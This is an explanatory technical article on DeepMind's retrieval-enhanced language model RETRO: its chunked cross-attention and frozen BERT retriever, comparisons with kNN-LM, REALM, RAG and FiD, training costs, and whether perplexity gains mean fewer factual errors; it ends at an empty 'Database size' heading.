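# Retrieval-augmented pretraining in RETRO and its effect on factual errors

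## Background: knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a database

RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) is a language model that the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2021. An ordinary language model stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. RETRO also has a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens of text. While it scores or writes a passage, it looks up similar passages in the database and uses them to predict what comes next. DeepMind trained it to do this from the start. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) found that RETRO predicted text better than models of about the same size that had no database. Prediction scores alone don't show whether RETRO also makes fewer false statements, or whether the text it looks up supports its statements.

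### How facts get into the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (RETRO's vocabulary has 128,000). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities computed for each of its tokens. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure does not single out facts, but the model learns them because some words are hard to predict without them. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, give the example of a sentence with a gap, "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom". A model that reliably fills the gap with "pound" must hold that fact somewhere.

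RETRO, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer, which keeps one vector for each token position and revises it layer by layer. Its feed-forward layers process each position separately, while its self-attention layers move information between positions. A self-attention layer scores each position's query vector against the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones, then gives the position an average of their value vectors, weighted by the scores. Cross-attention is the same calculation, except that the keys and values come from another text. For a position with vector h and another text whose vectors form the matrix Y, the result is softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V, where Q, K and V are matrices learned in training and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Cross-attention lets a retrieved passage affect a prediction without being added to the text that the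 model is continuing.

Researchers have traced stored facts mostly to the feed-forward layers and have found that larger models recall more of them, according to the literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026). But a model's weights can store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on datasets of growing size, including random data that leaves nothing to generalise from, and memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. An earlier estimate from synthetic facts, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), was about 2 bits. The largest model in the 2025 study had 1.5 billion parameters. If the 3.6-bit figure also holds for the largest RETRO model of 2021, which had 7.5 billion, its weights could hold about 27 billion bits, or 3.4 gigabytes. RETRO's database, at four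 bytes per token, takes up about 7,000 gigabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. That ratio exaggerates the difference, since much of the text is repetitive and much of the rest states no facts.

How well a language model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention the same people, places and things as a given question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, in models of up to 176 billion parameters. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts, and found that retrieval weakened the dependence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a reason to expect this pattern. No general rule predicts someone's birthday, so a model that saw it only once in training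 is likely to get it wrong, while a birthday as widely repeated as Einstein's seldom causes an error. Models can also lose facts they have learned, and the model in *LMEnt* (2025) kept gaining and losing facts throughout pretraining. A search can in principle find a passage that occurs only once, so a database should help most with rare facts.

### Perplexity and bits-per-byte

The usual score for a language model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each actual next token in text held out from training. A lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 does as well, on average, as one that gives equal chances to eight tokens, one of which is correct.

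Since different models cut text into tokens differently, Borgeaud and colleagues mostly report bits-per-byte. This takes the same log-probabilities in base 2, adds them up, and divides by the number of bytes in the text. The two measures convert by

perplexity = 2^(bits-per-byte × bytes per token),

which is the conversion that *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) uses, there with words in place of tokens. On C4, a large collection of web pages, DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval scored 0.78 bits-per-byte and the RETRO model of similar size scored 0.66. At about four bytes per token that is 3.12 against 2.64 bits per token, or perplexities near 8.7 and 6.2. The typical probability of the correct next token (strictly, its geometric mean) goes from about 11.5% to 16%.

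Bits-per-byte is not quite independent of the tokenizer, although Borgeaud and colleagues call it "tokenizer agnostic", as does *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to evaluation practice. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, point out that the measure is the product of tokens per byte and bits per token, and that changing the tokenizer changes both without the two changes cancelling. They tested models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. These models should have scored the same if the measure were tokenizer agnostic, but on English web text the best score came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The objection does not affect the comparison between RETRO and DeepMind's own baseline, which share a tokenizer, but it does apply to comparisons with other companies' models.

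Lower perplexity may not mean fewer factual errors, because perplexity averages over every token, and commas, formatting and familiar phrases count as much as names and dates. A model can improve its score substantially by getting layout right or by reproducing a passage it has found elsewhere. If the test text contains an error, a model scores better by predicting it.

### Truth, support and hallucination

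Factual accuracy is the degree to which a model's statements are true, and grounding is the degree to which the retrieved text supports them. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two differ. Suppose the retrieved text states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and someone asks where he lives. The text fully supports the answer "At 221B Baker Street", but that answer is false as a statement about the real London. It would be true to answer that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address, but the text does not support this.

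Liu and colleagues observe that a summarisation researcher might call the second answer a hallucination because it departs from the source, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. Because this definition covers so much, Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what counts as the truth, what information the model has access to, and which source prevails when sources conflict. Without that, a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations" by 40% is hard to interpret.

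True but unsupported answers also appear in benchmark results. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) examined the questions from one benchmark for which none of the documents their system retrieved contained the correct answer. The system still got 11.8% of them right, some perhaps from indirect clues in the documents and others from its weights. An accuracy score counts all of these answers as correct, although a strict test of whether the documents support them would reject most.

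So a test of one property does not measure the others. A system that follows its sources closely will repeat their mistakes, so it can be well grounded but inaccurate. Liu and colleagues likewise note that training may improve a model's scores on tests of faithfulness to a source document but lower its factual accuracy.

### Earlier ways to attach a database

RETRO had several predecessors. The simplest is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built by adding a lookup to a finished language model. For every token in a text collection they stored the model's internal vector for the words before it, together with the token itself. To predict a next token, the system finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one, turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution, and blends this with the model's own:

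p(next token) = λ × p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) × p(model).

On one Wikipedia benchmark, the best λ, the weight given to retrieval, was 0.25. A model trained on only 100 million tokens but able to search 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 15.17 for the same design trained on all 3 billion. This is encouraging for storing text outside the weights. However, the follow-up *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining two of the model's own internal representations, with no retrieval, recovered 55% of the improvement, so a better perplexity after adding a database need not come from the database's contents.

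REALM trains the retriever along with the model. It hides words in a sentence, fetches documents from Wikipedia, and predicts the hidden words from the sentence and the documents. A document's relevance score rises if it makes the correct words more likely than the other candidate documents do. Because training keeps changing the vectors used for search, Guu and colleagues had to rebuild the index every several hundred steps. Borgeaud and colleagues regard this as a severe limit on scale.

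RAG, a system by Lewis and colleagues, retrieves once per question. It combines a pretrained retriever with a pretrained text generator and fine-tunes them together on questions and answers. Its database is 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. The generator makes predictions from the question and each of the top passages separately, and the system combines these predictions, weighting each by the retriever's relevance score for the passage.

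FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder), introduced by Izacard and Grave (2020) in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, also retrieves once per question. The model encodes each passage separately, then reads all the encodings at once through cross-attention while writing the answer. Encoding cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages instead of with its square, which made it possible to use 100 passages per question. A 770-million-parameter version with Wikipedia answered 44.1% of questions correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark, compared with 36.6% for an 11-billion-parameter model with no retrieval. Both needed roughly the same amount of memory, but FiD used most of it for text instead of weights.

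### What RETRO added

Borgeaud and colleagues set these systems beside their own in a table, of which this is the relevant part:

| System | Tokens searched (order of magnitude) | One lookup per | Retriever | How retrieved text reaches the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | 10⁹ | token | fixed | blended into the output probabilities |
| REALM | 10⁹ | prompt | trained with the model | placed before the prompt |
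| RAG | 10⁹ | prompt | pretrained, then fine-tuned | cross-attention |
| FiD | 10⁹ | prompt | fixed | cross-attention |
| RETRO | 10¹² | chunk of 64 tokens | fixed | chunked cross-attention |

RETRO's database is about a thousand times larger than those of earlier retrieval systems by the table's rounded figures, and closer to five hundred times larger if its 1.75 trillion tokens are compared with the 3 or 4 billion in English Wikipedia. Searching by chunk makes this scale practical. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that kNN-LM, which stores a long vector for every token, needs 15 terabytes to cover Wikipedia alone, while RETRO needs 215 gigabytes. Searching for each chunk also lets the retrieved text change as a passage continues, whereas a system that searches once keeps using what it found for the prompt. RETRO retrieves throughout pretraining. REALM did so earlier, but for filling gaps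 in sentences, while RETRO is a general model that can continue any text.

Borgeaud and colleagues describe adding parameters to a model as doing two things at once: the model performs more computation, and it memorises more of its training data. To make models more efficient, they wanted to "decouple" the two, leaving the computation to the network and storing much of the knowledge in a database. Facts in the weights are also hard to update and to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes, while an engineer can edit a database and a reader can inspect the passages the model retrieved. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) pursues the same separation by changing the pretraining text instead. It replaces names with placeholders, so that the model has no names to attach facts to.

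Borgeaud and colleagues' main claim is that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, with 25 times fewer parameters (the exact ratio is about 23). They tested how well the models predict text from the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources, and RETRO beats GPT-3 on 13 of the 16 parts they report. But DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter baseline, which has no retrieval, already beats GPT-3 on 9 of the 16. Much of the match with GPT-3 must therefore come from something other than the database, perhaps differences in training data, so comparing RETRO with the baseline is more informative about the effect of retrieval.

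DeepMind claimed that RETRO improved prediction. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, Borgeaud and colleagues also described its continuations as "more factual" and illustrated this with two pairs of samples, one continuing the digits of pi and the other a passage about beavers.

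## How RETRO finds text and feeds it into the model

RETRO works through text in chunks of 64 tokens, roughly 50 words of English. At the end of each chunk, the system searches its database for similar chunks, and the transformer uses the results to predict the next 64 tokens. DeepMind fixed the search method before training, so training changes only the transformer, which learns to use the search results.

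### The database

DeepMind built the database from MassiveText, its collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and computer code. MassiveText contains about 5 trillion tokens, two thirds of them from books. During training, RETRO searched 600 billion tokens. For evaluation, Borgeaud and colleagues enlarged the database to 1.75 trillion tokens by using 4% of the books and all the rest of MassiveText. The larger database improved prediction without retraining. Going by their token counts, more than half of the larger database is general web text and less than 1% is Wikipedia, so a retrieved passage can easily be wrong.

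Each database entry has a key, which the search compares, and a value, which the model receives. To make the keys, DeepMind cut the documents into chunks of 64 tokens and ran each chunk through BERT, an earlier language model from Google that turns text into vectors. BERT produces one vector per token, and the average of these vectors is the chunk's key. The value holds 128 tokens of plain text: the chunk itself, called the neighbour (N), and the 64 tokens that follow it in its original document, called the continuation (F). To search for a chunk C, the system computes a key for C in the same way and looks for the entries at the smallest distance

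d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. In training, RETRO receives the two nearest entries for each chunk.

The database includes continuations because the model has already seen C. If N resembles C, the text that came after N is a clue to what comes after C. Borgeaud and colleagues illustrate this with the Wikipedia article on *Great Circle*, a 2021 novel, which they collected after the database. The third chunk covers the novel's reviews and its place on the bestseller list. The search for that chunk returned the reception section of another novel's article, which quoted a *Publishers Weekly* review. The fourth chunk of the *Great Circle* article also names *Publishers Weekly*, and RETRO gave those tokens a much higher probability with the retrieved text than without it.

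The model's statement is accurate, but the retrieved passage does not support it, because the passage contains nothing about *Great Circle*. It makes the name *Publishers Weekly* more likely because articles about novels tend to cite the same reviewers. If the magazine had not reviewed the novel, the same passage would have pushed the model towards an error.

RETRO can search 1.75 trillion tokens because it stores only one key per chunk. kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes for Wikipedia, and at that rate RETRO's text would take more than 6,500 terabytes. RETRO has 28 billion keys and needs 93 terabytes. That total is consistent with keys of 768 four-byte numbers, the vector length of the standard BERT model. The keys would take up 86 terabytes and the text itself 7 terabytes.

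Representing each chunk of about 50 words with one averaged vector probably makes RETRO's search less precise. Two chunks that differ only in a name or a date are likely to have very similar vectors, so a search from a passage about one person could return a similarly worded passage about someone else.

### Searching 28 billion keys

BERT's weights stay frozen during RETRO's training. If they changed, every key in the database would be out of date, because a query and a key can only be meaningfully compared if the same version of BERT produced both. DeepMind would then have to keep rebuilding the index, as happens in REALM.

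*InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) describes a 48-billion-parameter version of RETRO from the chipmaker NVIDIA, with a database of 1.2 trillion tokens. Turning the database's 19 billion chunks into BERT vectors took about 3,054 GPU hours. Training the model with retrieval then took 32,500 steps and about 70,000 GPU hours. Recomputing the vectors every 500 steps, or 65 times, would have taken almost 200,000 GPU hours, nearly three times as many as the training.

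Because the database stores passages as plain text, the part of the network that processes them can keep learning without making any entry out of date. But the search is not trained to pick passages that help the model. It returns the chunks whose BERT vectors lie closest, whether or not they contain what the model needs next. To check relevance, Borgeaud and colleagues restricted the search to Wikipedia and counted the links between the article being predicted and the articles it returned. These were typically two or three links apart, while random articles were more than five apart on average. The search therefore finds related text, but that text may not contain the right fact. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues rebuilt RETRO at a smaller scale in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). They replaced BERT with Sentence-BERT because it takes less computation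 to run and its shorter vectors take up less disk space.

Comparing a query with 28 billion keys one at a time would be far too slow, so RETRO uses an approximate search that examines only part of the database. DeepMind used the SCaNN library, which takes about 10 milliseconds per query for the full database. NVIDIA used Faiss instead, as Wang and colleagues describe. They compressed each vector to 64 bits, so an index of 19 billion chunks fits into less than a terabyte of memory. They also sorted the vectors into about 4.2 million clusters. The search first finds the clusters nearest to the query, using a graph that links neighbouring clusters, and then compares the query only with the chunks inside them. NVIDIA's setting covers 4,096 clusters per query, which is about a thousandth of the total, or roughly 19 million chunks.

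An approximate search sometimes misses the best match. To measure how often, Wang and colleagues searched for 10,000 chunks taken from the corpus and checked whether each chunk appeared among its own 2,000 best matches. It did 93% of the time at 4 milliseconds per query, the setting NVIDIA chose. A wider search found the chunk every time but took 21 milliseconds, and a narrower one took 2.5 milliseconds and found it 88% of the time. An exact copy should be the easiest match to find, and RETRO uses only the top two matches, so it presumably misses the true nearest neighbour more than 7% of the time, which can keep a fact in the database from reaching the model.

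Even a few milliseconds of search per chunk is too slow for training, because the network processes chunks much faster than that. But BERT is frozen, so a training chunk's neighbours never change, and DeepMind could find them all in advance and save them with the training data. The conference slides by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, titled *RETRO*, list this preprocessing as one of the method's three main ingredients, along with the frozen retriever and the use of chunks. The documentation for NVIDIA's *RETRO Model* also describes training the index on a sample of chunks, adding all the chunks to it, and then fetching the neighbours before pretraining starts. The search took about 1,736 CPU hours for the 100 billion tokens on which NVIDIA trained its 48-billion-parameter model with retrieval.

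During training, the closest match for a chunk would normally be the chunk itself, because the database contains the training text. Its continuation would be exactly the text the model is supposed to predict, so the model could get a near-perfect score by copying. To prevent this, DeepMind discards every neighbour that comes from the same document as the training sequence, and Norlund and colleagues do the same. The filter checks a chunk's source but not its wording, so a copy of the same article on another website would pass and still contain the text to be predicted.

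### The retrieval encoder

A small transformer, the retrieval encoder, processes the retrieved text and feeds it into the main transformer, the decoder, which predicts the next token. The encoder turns each retrieved passage of 128 tokens into 128 vectors, processing each passage separately, as FiD does. Unlike the decoder's tokens, each token in a passage can use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, because the retrieved text is already complete.

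The encoder also uses the chunk that prompted the search. The decoder first runs its lower layers, up to and including the self-attention of the first layer that will use retrieved text. This produces 64 vectors for the chunk, which the encoder attends to through its own cross-attention layer. The same passage can therefore produce different vectors depending on the chunk that retrieved it. For instance, a passage about a novel could yield vectors that emphasise the novel's reviews when the current chunk is about reviews, and its plot when the chunk is about plot. Once the encoder has finished, the decoder runs its remaining layers.

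At every model size, the encoder has only two layers and vectors of length 896, and it adds about 19 million parameters. The encoder and the new cross-attention layers make the smallest RETRO model 30% larger than its baseline (172 million parameters against 132 million) and the largest 8% larger (7.5 billion against 7.0 billion).

### Chunked cross-attention

The decoder uses the encoder's vectors in its chunked cross-attention (CCA) layers. A RETRO block is an ordinary decoder block with CCA inserted between self-attention and the feed-forward layer. Every third block is a RETRO block. In the smallest, 12-layer model, these are layers 6, 9 and 12.

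Let m be the chunk length (64), h the decoder's vector at some position, and Eᵤ the encoder's vectors for everything that the search returned for chunk u. Then, for i from 1 to m,

CCA(H, E) at position um + i − 1 = CA(h at position um + i − 1, Eᵤ).

Here CA is the cross-attention described earlier, with Eᵤ as the other text, and the layer adds its result to the vector already at that position. RETRO joins the vectors of all the retrieved passages into one list before computing the softmax, so the weights add up to one across both neighbours and their continuations. A position can therefore put nearly all its weight on a few tokens of one passage and almost none on the other.

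The formula is easier to follow in the small case that Borgeaud and colleagues draw. A sequence of 12 tokens has three chunks of 4, and the search returns two passages of 5 tokens for each chunk. In a language model the vector at position 4 serves to predict token 5, and so on. With m = 4 and u = 1 the formula covers positions 4 to 7, and with u = 2 it covers positions 8 to 11:

| Positions | Tokens they predict | Retrieved text they use |
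|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 | none |
| 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 | the passages found for chunk 1 (tokens 1 to 4) |
| 8 to 11 | 9 to 12 | the passages found for chunk 2 (tokens 5 to 8) |
| 12 | 13, if the text continues | the passages found for chunk 3 (tokens 9 to 12) |

The CCA layer leaves the vectors at positions 1 to 3 unchanged. Position 4 is also in chunk 1, but it uses the text retrieved for chunk 1 because each position predicts the token after it. By position 4 the model has processed all of chunk 1, so it can use the results of a search for that chunk. Position 4 predicts token 5, the first token of chunk 2, and the retrieved text should help with that prediction.

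Position 3 cannot attend to the passages retrieved for chunk 1, because the search used all four tokens of the chunk, including token 4, which position 3 is supposed to predict. The passages would therefore reveal something about token 4. The encoder's vectors would reveal even more, because the encoder has attended to the decoder's vectors for the whole chunk. Under the offset rule, no prediction depends on a later token, so RETRO can generate text one token at a time, and its prediction scores are directly comparable with those of ordinary language models.

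Position 9 attends to the passages for chunk 2 and has no direct access to those for chunk 1. It can still use the earlier passages indirectly, because its self-attention in later blocks draws on positions 4 to 7, whose vectors already contain information from those passages. Information the model took from an early search can therefore affect everything that follows, although it reaches later positions in condensed form. If the decoder did not pick up a name or number from an early passage at the time, that detail may no longer be available when it becomes relevant.

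This indirect route reduces computation. At RETRO's actual settings, each position attends to 2 × 128 = 256 retrieved tokens per CCA layer. A 2,048-token sequence has 32 chunks, so its searches return 8,192 tokens in total. If positions attended to the results of all earlier searches, those near the end would each have to process almost 8,000 retrieved tokens. Placing all the retrieved text in the model's ordinary input would lengthen that input to 10,240 tokens, and self-attention would compare about 25 times as many pairs of tokens as it does for the sequence alone. CCA adds only about half a million comparisons per layer to the 2.1 million that self-attention already makes.

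Attention layers need some information about where tokens stand relative to each other, and CCA treats a chunk and its retrieved passage as if they began at the same point. The distance between the i-th position served by a search and the j-th token of a retrieved passage is i − j + 63. The last token of the current chunk (i = 1) is therefore at distance 0 from the last token of the neighbour (j = 64) and at distance −1 from the first token of the continuation (j = 65). If the current text follows the retrieved passage word for word, the correct next token is always at distance −1. The model can learn this one rule and apply it at every position, so CCA is well suited to copying from close matches.

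RETRO also works with retrieval switched off. Skipping the CCA layers leaves an ordinary transformer, and training already includes some prediction without retrieved text, because the first chunk of a sequence never has any. Borgeaud and colleagues call the model RETRO[ON] when it uses retrieved text and RETRO[OFF] when the same weights run without it. Comparing them isolates the effect of the retrieved text.

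### Which parts matter

To find out what each part contributes, Borgeaud and colleagues trained versions of their smallest model with one feature changed at a time and measured how well each predicted web pages from C4. They used a shortened training run of 157 billion tokens. Lower is better:

| Version | Bits-per-byte on C4 |
|---|---|
| Full RETRO | 0.822 |
| No retrieval | 0.987 |
| Neighbours only, without continuations | 0.950 |
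| Continuations only, without neighbours | 0.895 |
| One retrieved entry per chunk in training | 0.858 |
| Four retrieved entries per chunk in training | 0.847 |
| Encoder does not attend to the current chunk | 0.829 |
| No position information in cross-attention | 0.826 |
| Encoder and decoder share token embeddings | 0.823 |
| Encoder with six layers | 0.821 |
| CCA in layer 1 only | 0.827 |
| CCA in layer 6 only | 0.823 |
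| CCA in layer 12 only | 0.831 |
| CCA in every third layer, starting from layer 1 | 0.823 |
| CCA in every layer | 0.860 |

Retrieval lowers the score by 0.165 bits-per-byte. Continuations alone provide 56% of this improvement and neighbours alone provide 22%. The remaining 22% comes from using both together. A continuation is probably more useful when the model also has the passage it continues, because the model can then compare that passage with the current chunk and estimate how well they match.

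The other changes matter much less. Letting the encoder attend to the current chunk improves the result by 0.007. Tripling the encoder's depth improves it by only 0.001 and makes training 20% slower, and NVIDIA's preliminary tests also found no benefit from a deeper encoder. A single CCA layer in the middle of the network does almost as well as three. The table gives one figure per version and doesn't show how much the results would vary if DeepMind repeated the training, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may be due to chance.

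Two results are odd. Training with four entries per chunk gave a clearly worse score than training with two, although Borgeaud and colleagues say only that it brought no substantial improvement. CCA in every layer was also worse than CCA in a single layer. Evidently, retrieving more text or attending to it in more layers does not always help, at least in a model this small.

DeepMind chose these settings by testing how well the model predicted web text and how fast it trained, and did not test factual accuracy. A two-layer encoder may be enough to recognise a matching passage and pick up its wording, but checking whether the passage is about the right person or year could need more layers. The table does not show whether it does, because names and dates are a small share of the tokens on a web page.

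### What retrieval adds to the cost of training

RETRO's extra layers and retrieved text make each training step more expensive. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, reproduced RETRO at NVIDIA, since DeepMind had not released its code or trained models. They trained RETRO and ordinary models on the same 330 billion tokens, with the same decoder and the same number of steps, and reported the GPU hours for three sizes:

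| Ordinary model | GPU hours without retrieval | GPU hours with retrieval | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters | 1,240 | 1,560 | 25.8% |
| 357 million parameters | 3,600 | 4,480 | 24.4% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 12,000 | 13,440 | 12.0% |

*InstructRetro*, a later NVIDIA paper, reports 27% to 37% extra compute for five model sizes from 823 million to 43 billion parameters. The percentage shows no downward trend with size, so the low figure for the 1.3-billion-parameter model does not appear to mean that the extra compute shrinks as models grow. For the largest of the five, total training compute rose by only 2.58%, because NVIDIA first trained it as an ordinary model on 1.1 trillion tokens and used retrieval only for the last 100 billion.

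Building the database takes compute beyond what training the model uses. The BERT vectors took 3,054 GPU hours, and the 19-billion-chunk index took less than four hours to train on a machine with eight GPUs and 192 CPU hours to fill. This is small next to the 70,000 GPU hours of training, but it would be a larger share for a small model. At the same speed, computing the vectors for the 5.3 billion chunks in the earlier NVIDIA database would take about 850 GPU hours, more than two thirds of what the 126-million-parameter model took to train. However, a developer only has to build the database once and can then use it for models of every size.

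When RETRO is compared with a model "of the same size", it usually has 8% to 30% more parameters and has used perhaps a quarter more computing time in training. A model without retrieval would also improve somewhat with the same extra resources. The difference is modest compared with the tenfold increase in parameters that Borgeaud and colleagues say would match RETRO's gain, but it can matter when RETRO has only a small advantage on a test of factual accuracy.

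### Generating text

Given a prompt of 64 tokens, RETRO computes the prompt's BERT vector, searches for similar passages, encodes them and uses them to write the next 64 tokens. The chunk it has just written becomes the next query, and the process repeats. A false statement in one chunk is therefore included in the next query, which may retrieve text that resembles the error.

Short prompts are a problem for this scheme because the first search needs a complete chunk. Positions 1 to 63 receive no retrieved text, so after a 20-token question, the model would write the first 44 tokens of its answer from its weights alone. Most factual questions have much shorter answers, so the database would have no effect on those answers.

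NVIDIA's solution is left padding, which means putting filler tokens before the prompt. With 44 filler tokens, the 20-token question ends at position 64, the first position that can use retrieved text, so the search result is available from the first word of the answer. DeepMind did the same when it tested RETRO on questions, placing "answer:" at the end of the first chunk. Wang and colleagues recommend left padding for longer prompts too. Without it, the first chunk of a 100-token prompt ends at token 64, and the search doesn't use the last 36 tokens, which are probably the most relevant. With 28 filler tokens, the search uses the last chunk, which contains the final 64 tokens of the prompt.

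For fine-tuning on questions and answers, NVIDIA pads the question on the left and the answer on the right. This always puts them in separate chunks, so the search run for the question chunk cannot include any of the answer.

The developer also has to decide how often to search again. Wang and colleagues call the number of tokens between searches the retrieval step. At a retrieval step of 1, the system searches after every token, using the latest 64 tokens as the query. This gives the most relevant passages but is slow. NVIDIA's 4 milliseconds per query applies to large batches. A single query takes about 0.1 seconds, so searches for a 200-token text would take about 20 seconds. At a retrieval step of 64, the same text needs four searches, which take 0.4 seconds. By the end of each chunk, however, the model is using passages that the system found for text 63 tokens back, which may no longer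 be relevant if the subject has changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest a small step for short answers and a large one for long passages, and they used a step of 64 to test the quality of longer texts. The larger step gives the model less up-to-date evidence for each statement, so a result on short questions may not carry over to essays or articles, even with the same model and database.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PipeRAG* that searching can take up a considerable share of the time needed to generate text. The network runs on GPUs, while a database this large usually sits on ordinary processors with more memory. In RETRO, either the GPUs or the processors are always waiting for the other. PipeRAG starts the next search before the current chunk is complete, using a query that ends some tokens earlier. It then drops the same number of tokens from the start of each retrieved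 passage, since those probably correspond to text the model has already written.

PipeRAG also changes the attention pattern so that it can search more often than every 64 tokens, and it adjusts how much of the database to scan so that each search finishes just as the model needs the result. With databases of up to 200 billion tokens, it generated text up to 2.6 times faster than RETRO without raising perplexity. At equal speed, it lowered perplexity by up to 0.93. Jiang and colleagues measured quality only by perplexity, so it is still unclear whether slightly outdated queries lead to more factual errors.

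## Prediction tests: perplexity as the database grows

Most of DeepMind's own tests of RETRO, like the tests of PipeRAG, measure how well a model predicts text. Retrieval improved the score on every test set. RETRO needed 4% fewer bits than the baseline to encode the text in one set and 66% fewer in another. The gain depends heavily on how much text similar to the test set the database contains.

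### Models and test sets

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four pairs of models. The baseline models have 132 million, 368 million, 1.3 billion and 7.0 billion parameters. The corresponding RETRO models, which add retrieval layers, have 172 million, 425 million, 1.5 billion and 7.5 billion. Each model was trained on 419 billion tokens.

With its database of 1.75 trillion tokens, RETRO can search about four times as much text during the tests as the baseline processed in training. Some of its advantage probably comes from this extra text. A baseline trained on 1.75 trillion tokens would presumably have improved too, but it would have needed about four times as much training, while RETRO needed only a larger index.

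To keep test text out of the training data and the database, DeepMind compared documents by the 13-token sequences they contain. It removed a training document if that document and a test document shared at least 80% of their combined distinct sequences. The filter compares whole documents, so a long web page that quotes a test article in full can stay in the data.

The models scored text in windows of 2,048 tokens, and each window started 1,024 tokens after the previous one. After the first window, a model therefore has at least 1,024 tokens of context for every new token it scores. These are the results for the largest pair:

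| Test set | Baseline | RETRO[OFF] | RETRO[ON] |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (bits-per-byte) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 (bits-per-byte) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Curation Corpus (bits-per-byte) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Wikitext103 (perplexity) | 10.65 | 10.40 | 2.22 |
| LAMBADA (last words guessed correctly) | 69% | 70% | 73% |

A perplexity of 2.22 on Wikitext103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, means that RETRO gave the correct next token a typical probability of 45%, compared with 9% for the baseline. No model of this size can predict unseen encyclopedia text so well. DeepMind had deleted the test articles from its copy of Wikipedia, but other websites reproduce Wikipedia text. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the result largely to RETRO's ability to use this overlapping text.

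Curation Corpus is at the other extreme. It pairs news articles with summaries, and the test scores only the summary. The model has just processed the article, which contains everything in the summary, so the database adds little. C4 falls in between. It consists of web pages, as does more than half of the database, so a search often finds a page on the same subject, and sometimes one with the same wording.

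LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that requires the whole passage. The smallest RETRO model gets 52% right and its baseline gets 42%. With retrieval off, the same RETRO model still gets 47%, so half of its lead does not come from text retrieved during the test.

On C4, RETRO[OFF] matches the baseline to two decimals at all four sizes. It should predict worse than the baseline if training with retrieval had kept knowledge out of RETRO's weights, as DeepMind intended. The database therefore appears to add to what the weights store instead of replacing it.

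Borgeaud and colleagues describe the gain from retrieval as constant across model sizes. On C4, the gain falls from 0.16 bits-per-byte for the smallest model to 0.12 for the largest, but it stays at 15% to 16% of the baseline's score because larger models need fewer bits. On LAMBADA, the accuracy gain shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

### Articles newer than the database

The September 2021 set contains 23 Wikipedia articles that volunteers wrote or heavily edited that month, after DeepMind had collected its data. They include articles on Hurricane Ida, the tennis player Emma Raducanu, the 2021 Afghan protests and the drift-barrier hypothesis in genetics. Borgeaud and colleagues chose the articles by hand and removed those that relied heavily on stock wording. The remaining text overlaps very little with the database, so RETRO cannot score well by retrieving a copy.

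Retrieval still helped at every model size, by 0.04 to 0.06 bits-per-byte, or 6% to 7%. This is the best evidence in the main results that RETRO can use text that is merely related to what it is predicting. But the evidence is weak because the set has only 23 articles. All four pairs of models scored those same articles, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold for others.

Borgeaud and colleagues also picked out tokens on which retrieval helped. The article on the 2020 Summer Paralympics mentions that the organisers originally scheduled the Games for 25 August to 6 September 2020. The search returned passages that gave these dates, and RETRO predicted the dates much better with the passages than without. The passages support the article's statement, but one was written before the postponement and described the Games as still to come in 2020. A model that relied on it to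 state when the Games took place would get the year wrong.

Another article covers the 2021 All-Ireland Gaelic football final between Tyrone and Mayo. The search found an article about the 2018 final, which Tyrone lost to Dublin, and the name "Tyrone" became much more probable. The prediction was correct, but an article about the 2018 final is not evidence of who reached the 2021 final.

The 23 articles cannot show whether retrieval gives a model new facts, because the database is older than the events. To test that, DeepMind would have had to add text from September 2021 to the database and run the models again. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest such updates as a way to keep a model current that takes little compute, but they do not report that experiment.

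### Database size

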